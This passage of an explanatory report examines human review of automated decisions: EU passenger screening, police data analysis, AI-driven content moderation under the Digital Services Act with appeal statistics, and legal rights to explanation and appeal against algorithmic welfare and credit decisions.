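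EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* treats the figure as ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The Court instead concluded that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review that follows, as quoted in Verfassungsblog (2023). The figure partly supports the Court, because reviewers who reject five hits in six are plainly not rubber-stamping them. It does not show that the travellers whose hits they accepted were criminals, or how many criminals the software missed.

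Wagner was more sceptical about human judgement at the border. He cited an estimate by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Based on conversations with knowledgeable people, he thought a police officer was highly unlikely to ignore a lead from the system. The Commission's figures cover staff who review hits before passing them on, not officers who meet the traveller, so they do not refute his view. If officers follow nearly every lead, the earlier review is the traveller's main protection.

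The Court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, these must include objective criteria for verifying a hit, and the people concerned must be told enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria behind the hit, and so must the traveller, unless state security prevents it. This compromise lets travellers defend themselves without requiring police to publish criteria that smugglers could then evade.

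The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention. The Directive requires the criteria to be set in advance, and an opaque system could make it impossible to understand why it had flagged someone, which would prevent a reviewer from verifying the result and the traveller from contesting it. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a statement by a member of the European Parliament, describes the ruling as a ban on using "black box" machine learning to score passengers. The Court's wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers a model that learns from past cases once and then stays fixed, although the Court's objection to opacity would apply to that model too.

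### Police data analysis in Germany

Police can also search files they already hold for connections that no investigator has noticed. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed such analysis. Hesse's police used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It could combine databases compiled for different purposes, including records about witnesses, victims and people who had merely reported a crime.

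The court held that using personal data for a new purpose intrudes on people's right to control it, and that analysing the data is a separate intrusion, because linking old records can reveal things about a person that no single record showed. How serious the analysis is depends on the type and amount of data and on the method. Looking up a suspect's known addresses in a few files is a mild intrusion. Using software to search everyone's records for suspicious patterns, or to calculate how dangerous individuals are, is a far more serious one.

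The permitted method then determines how much reason for suspicion police need. A law that allows serious intrusion must limit it to protecting particularly important interests, such as life and liberty, and require at least an *identifiable danger*, meaning facts that point to a specific threat. A law that restricts the data and methods can set a lower threshold. The court did not rule out self-learning systems, but it required special procedural safeguards for them.

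The contested provisions in Hesse and Hamburg allowed police to analyse data to prevent serious crimes before any identifiable danger existed, with hardly any limits on which data or methods they used. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's remain in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. It accepted that police may need such software to find connections under time pressure. But an officer who later discards a false lead cannot undo the intrusion, because it occurs when the software searches the files.

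In the United States, police can act on a prediction without meeting a comparable threshold. *Probable cause* (Cushing, 2026) describes reporting by the news site 404 Media on secretive Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Cushing calls these stops pretextual. American law generally allows an officer to stop a car for a genuine traffic offence even if the officer's real motive is different. The prediction therefore doesn't have to amount to reasonable suspicion, and the driver may never learn that it existed.

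### The AI Act's rules for police

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some police uses of AI and sets out what people must do in others. It distinguishes live biometric identification from later identification, such as a search using a still from a recording.

| Police use | Main rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Prohibited if based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
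| Acting on a biometric identification, live or later | Two competent people must separately confirm it first | EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate |
| Searching for a suspect in recordings | A court or similar authority must approve the search in advance or within 48 hours | No approval needed for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the offence |
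| Identifying people live in public places | Prohibited | Listed purposes such as finding abduction victims, generally with prior approval |

Under the ban on prediction, police may not use software to label a man a likely burglar because of his address, debts and type of car. If a witness has seen him leave a burgled house, police may use software to help assess whether he was involved. Because the facts must come before the software's assessment, having an official review a profile afterwards does not make it lawful.

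Because of the word "solely", a police force could still add a minor fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The ban also covers only predictions about people, so software that ranks streets by expected burglaries generally falls outside it. Spain's VioGén probably does too, since it assesses cases in which a woman has already reported violence.

The two-person rule resembles the check in South Wales, but the Act also requires the people doing the check to have competence, training and authority. Both people may still look at the same two pictures and make the same mistake, as the three sign-offs in Detroit suggest. The exemption also lets governments remove the rule for police, even though police mistakes can put people in jail.

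For later matches, the Act also bars police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. This rule is similar to the general limit in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. It would prohibit an arrest like Osorio's, if his account is right, but its effect on a case like Williams's is less certain. Detroit police were trying to identify an unknown thief, so they would not have needed approval for the search. They could also have argued that the arrest rested on the line-up as well as the match. The Detroit settlement explicitly rules out that argument, but the Act does not address it. A European court could reach the same result by asking, as in SCHUFA, how strongly the later step drew on the earlier one.

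The rules on live identification similarly bar adverse decisions based solely on the system's output. In urgent cases police may start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop using the system and delete the data if the authority refuses. By then officers may already have stopped someone in the street because of a false alert. A brief stop for questions may not count as an adverse legal effect. If it does not, the two-person check is the only one of these safeguards that applies before the stop, unless national law has removed it.

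## Content moderation: automated removal and human appeal

Content moderation means enforcing the law and a platform's own rules on what users publish. Online platforms usually let software remove a post and have a person review it only if the user complains. By contrast, the EU's AI Act normally requires two people to confirm a face match before police act on it.

### From upload to court

Moderation can begin while a post is still uploading. Software computes a digital fingerprint of an image or video and compares it with the fingerprints of files that the platform has banned or a copyright owner has registered. A match can block the upload immediately. Matching does not consider how a file is used, so it may block both a propaganda clip and a news report that shows the clip to discuss it.

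If nothing matches, a classifier or a language model scores how likely the post is to break a given rule. If the score is above a high threshold, the software removes the post. If it falls in a middle band, the platform may show the post to fewer people, send it to a moderator, or both. Below that band, the post stays up unless somebody reports it. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook*, describes how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks posts in the moderators' queue by urgency, based on their severity, their spread and the likelihood of a violation. The moderators' decisions then become training data for the software.

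Moderators often disagree about hard cases. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for the hanging of public officials, himself included, and a news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times. Two reviewers disagreed about whether it broke Meta's rules, and a team of specialists decided to leave it up. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that chooses which cases to hear, agreed with the specialists.

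When a platform restricts a post or an account in the EU, it has to send the user a statement of reasons. The user can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body, or go to court.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose users publish a million posts in a day and 1% of them break a rule. A model scores every post from 0 to 1, with these results:

| Score | Posts that break the rule | Harmless posts |
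|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 5,000 | 500 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Below 0.50 | 1,500 | 979,000 |

If the platform automatically removes every post that scores 0.95 or more, it wrongly removes 500 harmless posts and leaves 5,000 harmful ones up. At a threshold of 0.80, it wrongly removes 2,500 and leaves 3,000 up. At 0.50, it wrongly removes 11,000 and leaves 1,500 up. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 therefore adds one wrongful removal for every extra harmful post caught, while lowering it from 0.80 to 0.50 adds almost six. The model's scores cannot determine which of these trade-offs is acceptable. A platform might reasonably accept the second for bomb-making instructions and reject even the first for insults.

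Moderators can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the software removes only posts scoring 0.95 or more and sends those between 0.50 and 0.95 to moderators, who judge nine out of ten correctly. They receive 14,000 posts, remove 3,150 of the 3,500 harmful ones and wrongly remove 1,050 of the 10,500 harmless ones. Overall, the platform wrongly removes 1,550 posts and leaves 1,850 harmful ones up, both fewer than under automatic removal at 0.80. At 30 seconds a post, reviewing the 14,000 posts would take 17 moderators a seven-hour day.

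However, the software removes the 500 harmless posts with the highest scores before any moderator sees them, and a person will look at them only if their authors complain.

### Why private companies have these duties

A platform is a private company with the freedom to do business, and its users have accepted its terms. But few of them could have negotiated those terms, and someone who loses an account may not find the same audience elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to create a favourable environment for public debate and has held that social networks have certain obligations concerning their users' posts. Vargas Penagos argues that EU moderation rules should be read in light of this case law because platforms can grant or deny access to public debate.

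States also act through platforms. When a statute requires a platform to remove illegal content, the platform's staff or software decide what the law forbids, usually before any court does. Officials can also informally ask a platform to check a post against its own rules. If the platform removes the post, the user may learn only that it broke those rules, and the state has suppressed speech without having to show a legal basis. The Oversight Board (2026) recommended that Meta disclose the role of government requests and automation in reviewing or disabling accounts.

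Published data give little indication of whether platforms moderate content under public law or under their own rules. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed data from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Pinterest stated that when content violates both the law and their policies, they report it as a breach of their terms. Only Snapchat systematically marked such overlaps, in 28.9% of cases.

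These arguments justify different duties for different platforms. A forum that relies on volunteer moderators has neither Instagram's power nor its resources, and EU law takes size into account. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks to society from their systems, including moderation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets the general rules for moderation in the EU.

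| Article | What the platform must do | Must a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain its use of automation in its terms, and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately | Not expressly |
| 15 | Publish reports on its moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools | Not expressly |
| 16 | Let anyone report illegal content, and decide on each notice promptly and without arbitrariness | Not expressly |
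| 17 | Give reasons for each restriction and disclose any use of automation | Not expressly |
| 20 | Offer a free complaint system for six months after a decision | Yes: qualified staff must supervise it, and it may not decide solely by automated means |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with certified independent dispute bodies, whose decisions do not bind it | The review takes place outside the platform |

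The DSA therefore allows software to make the first decision alone. Vargas Penagos reconciles this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the general limit on solely automated decisions. He argues that a removal has a legal effect because it applies the contract between user and platform, but that the DSA is a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. This reading is less secure for posts that reveal someone's religion, health or political opinions, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for such data.

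Article 20(6), on complaints, is also open to interpretation. It requires supervision and prohibits deciding solely by automated means. Griffin and Stallman, whom Vargas Penagos cites, think it calls for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who would also improve the software, rather than for a large number of reviewers. A platform could try to satisfy that reading by having experts check samples of a model's decisions on complaints. But the prohibition would add little if supervising the system were enough, so the better reading is that a person must contribute to the decision on each complaint. Approving a model's answer in a few seconds would be what Wagner calls quasi-automation.

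Special laws go further for some kinds of content. The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 gives platforms one hour to remove material after an order from a competent authority, except in very exceptional circumstances. It does not oblige them to use automated tools, but if they use technical measures against terrorist content, Article 5(3) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing lawful material. Vargas Penagos concludes that a person must be involved when software flags a post as terrorist, before any appeal. The Regulation doesn't specify whether someone must verify every removal or only a sample.

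That safeguard covers the platform's own measures but offers little protection against a mistaken order from an authority, because the one-hour deadline leaves hardly any time to question it. Critics also consider the Regulation's definition of terrorist content too broad, which makes both authorities' orders and platforms' own decisions more likely to cover lawful speech.

The Copyright Directive requires human review when a user complains about a blocked upload. The software may not have recognised a parody or a quotation, both of which the law can permit. Under the European Media Freedom Act, a very large platform must give news organisations its reasons and normally 24 hours to reply before it suspends their account or restricts their content. Ordinary users lack this protection. Moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so that law's requirements for human oversight do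 not apply to it.

### How much is automated, and how well it works

Platforms have to submit their statements of reasons to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, with 43% of decisions marked as fully automated. The database includes online marketplaces, so unsafe products and missing consumer information were among the most common violations, and the total is not a count of suppressed speech.

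A person did not necessarily examine the other 57%. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their own reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it had made them almost instantly. Pinterest marked 99% as partly automated in the database but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. The differences between platforms in these figures therefore largely reflect how each platform fills in the form.

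The error rates that the DSA requires platforms to report are easy to misread. Most platforms reported that their tools were more than 90% accurate. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, but a recall of 0.15%, meaning that its software caught only 0.15% of rule-breaking posts. Violations were so rare that software that removed nothing would have been about as accurate.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is more useful to someone whose post has been removed than recall, the share of violations that are caught. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, which would mean that its software missed about half of the violations. It also reported taking about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in six months. If 4% of them were wrong, that would be almost 7 million mistakes.

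Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, since software that works in English may fail in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### What happens when users appeal

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises the Commission's February 2026 review of the law. Users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Maynard added up the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed.

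Users do even better at outside dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, an Article 21 body, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could examine the content. The rate was 52% when users wanted their own content restored and 63% when they wanted someone else's removed. At User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, 72.1% of platform decisions that received a substantive legal review did not stand, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

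Like the Australian aged-care reviews, these cases come from people who chose to complain, so the percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They do show that reviewers found many first decisions wrong, and that platforms make mistakes in leaving posts up as well as in removing them. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech.

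Users who win a dispute often see no change in the platform's decision. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Platforms rarely cooperated in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these were eligible, but the body received the content and could decide on the merits in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

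Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days per case on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained about the removal of an artistic nude, which the photographer had blurred as Meta's rules required. The photographer got the image back in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a photograph, but a post about an election would be worthless by the time it was restored.

### Replacing the moderators

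As these appeal routes developed, the largest platforms cut their content moderation staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models took over about half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). One of these contractors, Covalen in Dublin, then announced 720 redundancies.

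TikTok made similar cuts. infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* lists 300 jobs cut in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025, and another 667 cuts planned in Ireland in July 2026. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, puts the Irish figure at about 300 and adds that TikTok promised hundreds of new specialist posts in Dublin, which may explain the difference. TikTok said that automated systems detected and deleted about 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. Former moderators described software that mistook a hand imitating a gun for a firearm and stains on a wall for blood.

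Meta defends the change by saying that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The argument is serious because moderators are tired, hurried and often distressed by what they watch, and a language model can handle satire and new slang better than older classifiers. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts of these tests do not explain what Meta counted as an error or which languages it included. The newer systems could therefore be better on average but worse in smaller languages, where Meta employees say the systems misread context most often.

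Infobae also reports that some moderation teams shrank to a half or a third of their former size, and that employees now find it much harder to reach anyone who can reverse a mistake. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase may partly reflect more people reporting to the group. Not all the incidents were errors, and not all were caused by AI. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, 98 had a documented response, and it is unknown whether a person wrote it.

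Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators at work and relied more on software. Wrongful removals and appeals both rose, according to a Commission document that Vargas Penagos cites. Today's models are far better than the classifiers of 2020, so the size of that effect is a poor guide to what would happen now. But Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. However good its models become, the company will still need people to make careful new decisions as the rules and the language change, so that the models can learn from them and testers can compare the models' output with them.

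Meta has promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that expert teams will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But the layoffs that followed included people who had handled appeals, according to The Next Web (2026), and more than 60,000 users signed a petition asking for human review. When journalists raised five disputed bans with Meta, the company said its older tools had made them.

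### The Commission's action on Meta's complaint system

In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let people challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could not explain why they disagreed or submit evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Until recently, then, even a diligent reviewer at Meta would have seen much the same material as the first decision-maker.

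On 30 November 2026 the Commission closed this part of its investigation by making Meta's commitments legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's explanation and let users attach up to three files. The company must also make its form for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

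The text box matters because officials in other fields improved on an algorithm mainly when they had information it lacked. A user can explain that a phrase was a quotation or that an apparent threat was a joke between friends. However, the commitments that The Brussels Times lists do not include a minimum number of staff to read these explanations. If a language model reads them and a moderator merely confirms its answer, the user will not get a better hearing despite having supplied better evidence.

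### Better statistics or an individual hearing

Many scholars of moderation think the law should concentrate on the moderation system as a whole. Vargas Penagos cites Barral Martínez's warning that a right to human review of every decision could defeat the purpose of automation. On this view, regulators should make platforms measure errors in random samples, compare them across languages and groups, and correct the thresholds and models responsible. Such checks can find mistakes that nobody appeals. They also protect people harmed by content that stays up, who may never learn that a decision was made about it.

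The usual objection to reviewing every removal is the volume, and the strength of that objection depends on what counts as review. The Commission's database contains 3.8 billion statements, or about 21 million a day. At 30 seconds each, about 25,000 moderators working seven-hour shifts could review them all, which is conceivable across 367 platforms. At ten minutes each, enough to read the surrounding conversation and consider a reply from the user, the work would require about 500,000 moderators. The shorter review is more affordable but also more likely to become rubber-stamping.

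Defenders of individual hearings reply that measuring an error rate does not help the person who suffered the error. The United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression has called for human review as part of the remedy when automated moderation violates someone's rights. A sample can show that 4% of removals are wrong, but those posts will not be restored unless someone also reviews them individually. Systemic safeguards also depend on individual judgements, because a platform can measure errors only if competent people first decide what the right decision was in each case. Outsiders also cannot rely on statistics alone as long as platforms report their figures as inconsistently as they did in 2025.

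For most posts, the systemic approach is still the better use of reviewers' time, because losing one comment does little harm and careful measurement will prevent more wrongful removals than a hurried glance at each post. The case for individual review is stronger when a platform disables an account, because the user may lose years of contacts and photographs or a source of income. *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* reports the Oversight Board's decision on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account permanently but criticised the lack of due process for people who lose their accounts. It recommended letting users give written reasons for an appeal and prioritising human review in borderline cases.

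The European Media Freedom Act's rule for news organisations, which requires platforms to give reasons and allow a day to reply before they decide, could serve as a model. Platforms could not offer this to every account. Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of Meta's statements of reasons concerned accounts, which comes to well over 100 million statements in six months for Facebook and Instagram together. Platforms would have to limit prior hearings to established accounts, with an exception for urgent danger, and would need a reliable way to tell established accounts from newly created spam accounts.

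## Reasons, hearings and appeals for the person affected

Suppose a welfare agency ends a woman's benefit. Its software counted a €900 deposit in her bank account as income, and an official approved the result. The money was a loan from her sister. To get the benefit back, she has to find out that the deposit was the reason, and then explain the loan to someone who will listen and can change the decision.

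### Four kinds of information

Lawyers and agencies use the word "transparency" for at least four different things.

| What the agency gives her | In her case | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it used an algorithm | "We check incomes with software" | Ask questions, and invoke rights that depend on automation |
| A general account of the logic | The software adds up a month's deposits and compares the total with a limit | Argue that the method is unlawful because loans are not income |
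| The reasons for her own result | It counted the €900 she received on 4 May | Prove that this payment was a loan |
| Access to code or data | The program itself, or the records used to test it | Ask an expert whether the program works as the agency claims |

An agency can disclose both a general description of its program and the code in full, and still leave a claimant unable to appeal. The description doesn't tell her which deposit caused the problem, and code is a poor substitute for individual reasons because few claimants can read it. But outsiders may need the code to check whether the agency has described its program correctly.

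The timing of reasons and hearings matters as much as their content. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required agencies to give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before stopping their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let an agency stop disability benefits before the full hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

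Under the EU's GDPR, a person can ask for information about an automated decision, and the organisation normally has one month to answer. A German benefit claimant usually has one month to object to a decision. If she asks for an explanation on the day the letter arrives and the agency takes its full month, she has to object before she knows what is wrong with the decision. The decision letter itself should therefore contain the reasons.

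### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The bureau told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

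In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

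An explanation of that kind would help the woman with the loan. If she were told "Without the €900 deposit, you would have kept your benefit", she would know exactly what to contest. Such an explanation is less useful if the answer is "if you were ten years younger", and it cannot prove that the organisation has described its calculation truthfully. An expert in CK's case thought that, to check the bureau's account, CK would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year of other scores from the same calculation. The Court did not give her all of that, but it required the bureau to explain any difference between the score it had disclosed and the one it had actually used.

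A company that claims trade secrecy must now hand the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

The ruling's main weakness is that the right covers only people subject to automated decisions under Article 22. An agency can therefore avoid the obligation if its officials really examine the cases.

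Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk AI systems, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only execute rules written by people. The software that added up the woman's deposits would probably fall outside the definition, although its mistake was just as damaging as a faulty prediction.

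France set stricter conditions earlier, in June 2018, when its Constitutional Council upheld a law allowing public bodies to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the agency must disclose its main characteristics on request. If secrecy prevents disclosure, the agency may not base the decision solely on the algorithm. Officials must also understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case, which rules out relying solely on software that rewrites its own rules without their control. If the person appeals to the agency, the agency may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

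### When the method is secret

Spanish electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, found that the program was rejecting some eligible people and asked for its source code. The authorities refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to give Civio access to the code.

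That ruling is compatible with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the EU Court held that a formula is not an adequate explanation. CK wanted to understand one result, whereas Civio wanted to compare a program with the law it was meant to apply. An expert can make that comparison because BOSCO applies fixed rules. The code of a statistical model would reveal much less without the training data and test results.

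American courts have treated secrecy as a question of due process, with different results. In the Wisconsin case that led to the warning notice for COMPAS scores, a judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him high risk. The company that developed COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court found no due process violation, because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

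Checking the inputs may not be enough, because a person can confirm every fact in her own file without discovering that the formula is flawed. Idaho, for example, used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell, the state's letters did not explain why, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. The claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* obtained the formula through the court and learned that the state had discarded about two thirds of its historical records as unusable when building it. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily.

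Houston's school district judged how much teachers had improved their pupils' results using scores that a private company calculated by a secret method, and could dismiss teachers who scored badly. Even the district could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He did not think the teachers could force the company to reveal its secrets, but reasoned that the district might have to stop dismissing teachers over scores they could not check. The district then settled and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

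The Houston judge's solution is better than the Wisconsin one. It leaves the company's secret intact and puts the burden of secrecy on the public body that chose a secret product, rather than on the person whose job or liberty is at stake.

### What visa applicants in Canada could learn

A government can publish a great deal about a system without telling applicants why it refused them. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Officers still screen those applicants for admissibility and make every decision to refuse. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published impact assessment and an outside technical review with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

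The technical review identified the model as a decision tree, a series of branching yes-or-no tests, and praised it as transparent. The department had kept this type of model instead of more complex ones because it was easier to explain. But the impact assessment gave little detail on which features the model used or how the sorting affected an application. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer, and the assessment repeatedly mentioned documents that the public could not see, such as records of bias testing.

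Applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. One user wrote that a friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stop and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter gave insufficient finances for the trip as the reason but did not specify how much would have been enough. Others compared waiting times or asked whether an American visa would speed things up. The assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but applicants wrote about job offers that would expire and parents who might miss a birth.

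The evidence on applicants is limited. Only about 5% of some 3,200 posts fell into the three groups that Das and colleagues linked to visitor visas, and people who post about a refusal are not typical applicants. The posts also cannot show whether the software affected any particular case. Officers could not have told applicants this either, because the department does not give them the sorting rules or the system's analysis. Withholding this information should protect officers from automation bias, but it also means that an officer who signs a refusal cannot explain why the file reached them when it did.

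### Reasons drafted by a language model

Officials can now replace such stock phrases with a letter that a language model writes for each case. Whether the letter contains the official's reasons depends on whether the official reached them before reading the draft. If the official first decides that the €900 was income, notes why, and then checks the draft against the notes, the model has supplied only the wording.

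An official might instead accept a risk score and then ask the model to justify the refusal. The letter might mention a missing payslip and an inconsistent address. Both may be true, but neither was the reason for the refusal. The claimant could answer both points and still lose, because the score that decided her case would remain unchallenged.

Courts dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal accepted late evidence that clarified a council's reasons but was reluctant to let new reasons replace them. The EU Court's phrase "actually applied" in CK's case suggests a similar focus on the original basis for a decision.

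Officials who sign a letter drafted by a model adopt its text and become responsible for it, but signing does not make a justification written after the decision an account of how they decided. The agency can show that the reasons are genuine by having officials record them before the model drafts anything, and by keeping both that record and the model's text for the appeal.

### Michigan's unread notices

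From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS searched for discrepancies in the records of people who were receiving benefits or had received them in the previous six years, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*. It then sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said that the questionnaire did not explain why they were under suspicion, and that anyone who failed to answer within ten days was automatically found to have committed fraud.

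Many of these people had no reason to look for a message from the agency. Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013, missed the July 2014 finding against him because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used. By the time he wrote to object, the agency claimed he owed more than $8,000. It took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late. Grant Bauserman objected on time to a bill for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund while his objection was pending. It later accepted that neither man owed anything.

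State auditors found in 2016 that Michigan's unemployment agency had not given people adequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal usually have better cases than those who don't, but the agency should still have examined the other findings when 92% of those appealed had failed.

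It did so only under pressure from auditors, lawsuits and a member of Congress. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Small Business Association of Michigan, gives the final results.

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The lower figure for investigators suggests that human involvement prevented some errors, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. The agency still had to withdraw more than four in ten of the findings that involved staff.

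### An appeal without new evidence

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It pays about 8 million people R370 (roughly US$23) a month. Software checks each applicant against government databases and measures how much money entered their bank account that month. If the total is above R624, the application fails.

Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the example of an unemployed grant applicant whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The check of the applicant's bank account counts the money as the applicant's own. The applicant could not correct this by producing the funeral bill on appeal, because the rules allowed only electronic appeals and barred new evidence. The person or system deciding the appeal had the same figures as before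 and would normally reach the same result.

The databases were unreliable too. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the social security agency rejected 2.1 million early applications because the applicants appeared in the unemployment insurance database, and it later admitted that up to 85% of those rejections may have been wrong.

Two civil society groups sued, and in January 2025 Judge Twala of the North Gauteng High Court ruled largely in their favour (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). He held that people must be able to apply at an office as well as online. He declared the bank and database checks invalid, and limited "income" to money received regularly from work, business or investments. The government had conceded during the hearing that the appeal process was too narrow. The judge struck the word "not" from the rule that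 appellants "may not" rely on new information, and wrote that an appeal should be a complete rehearing with a fresh decision.

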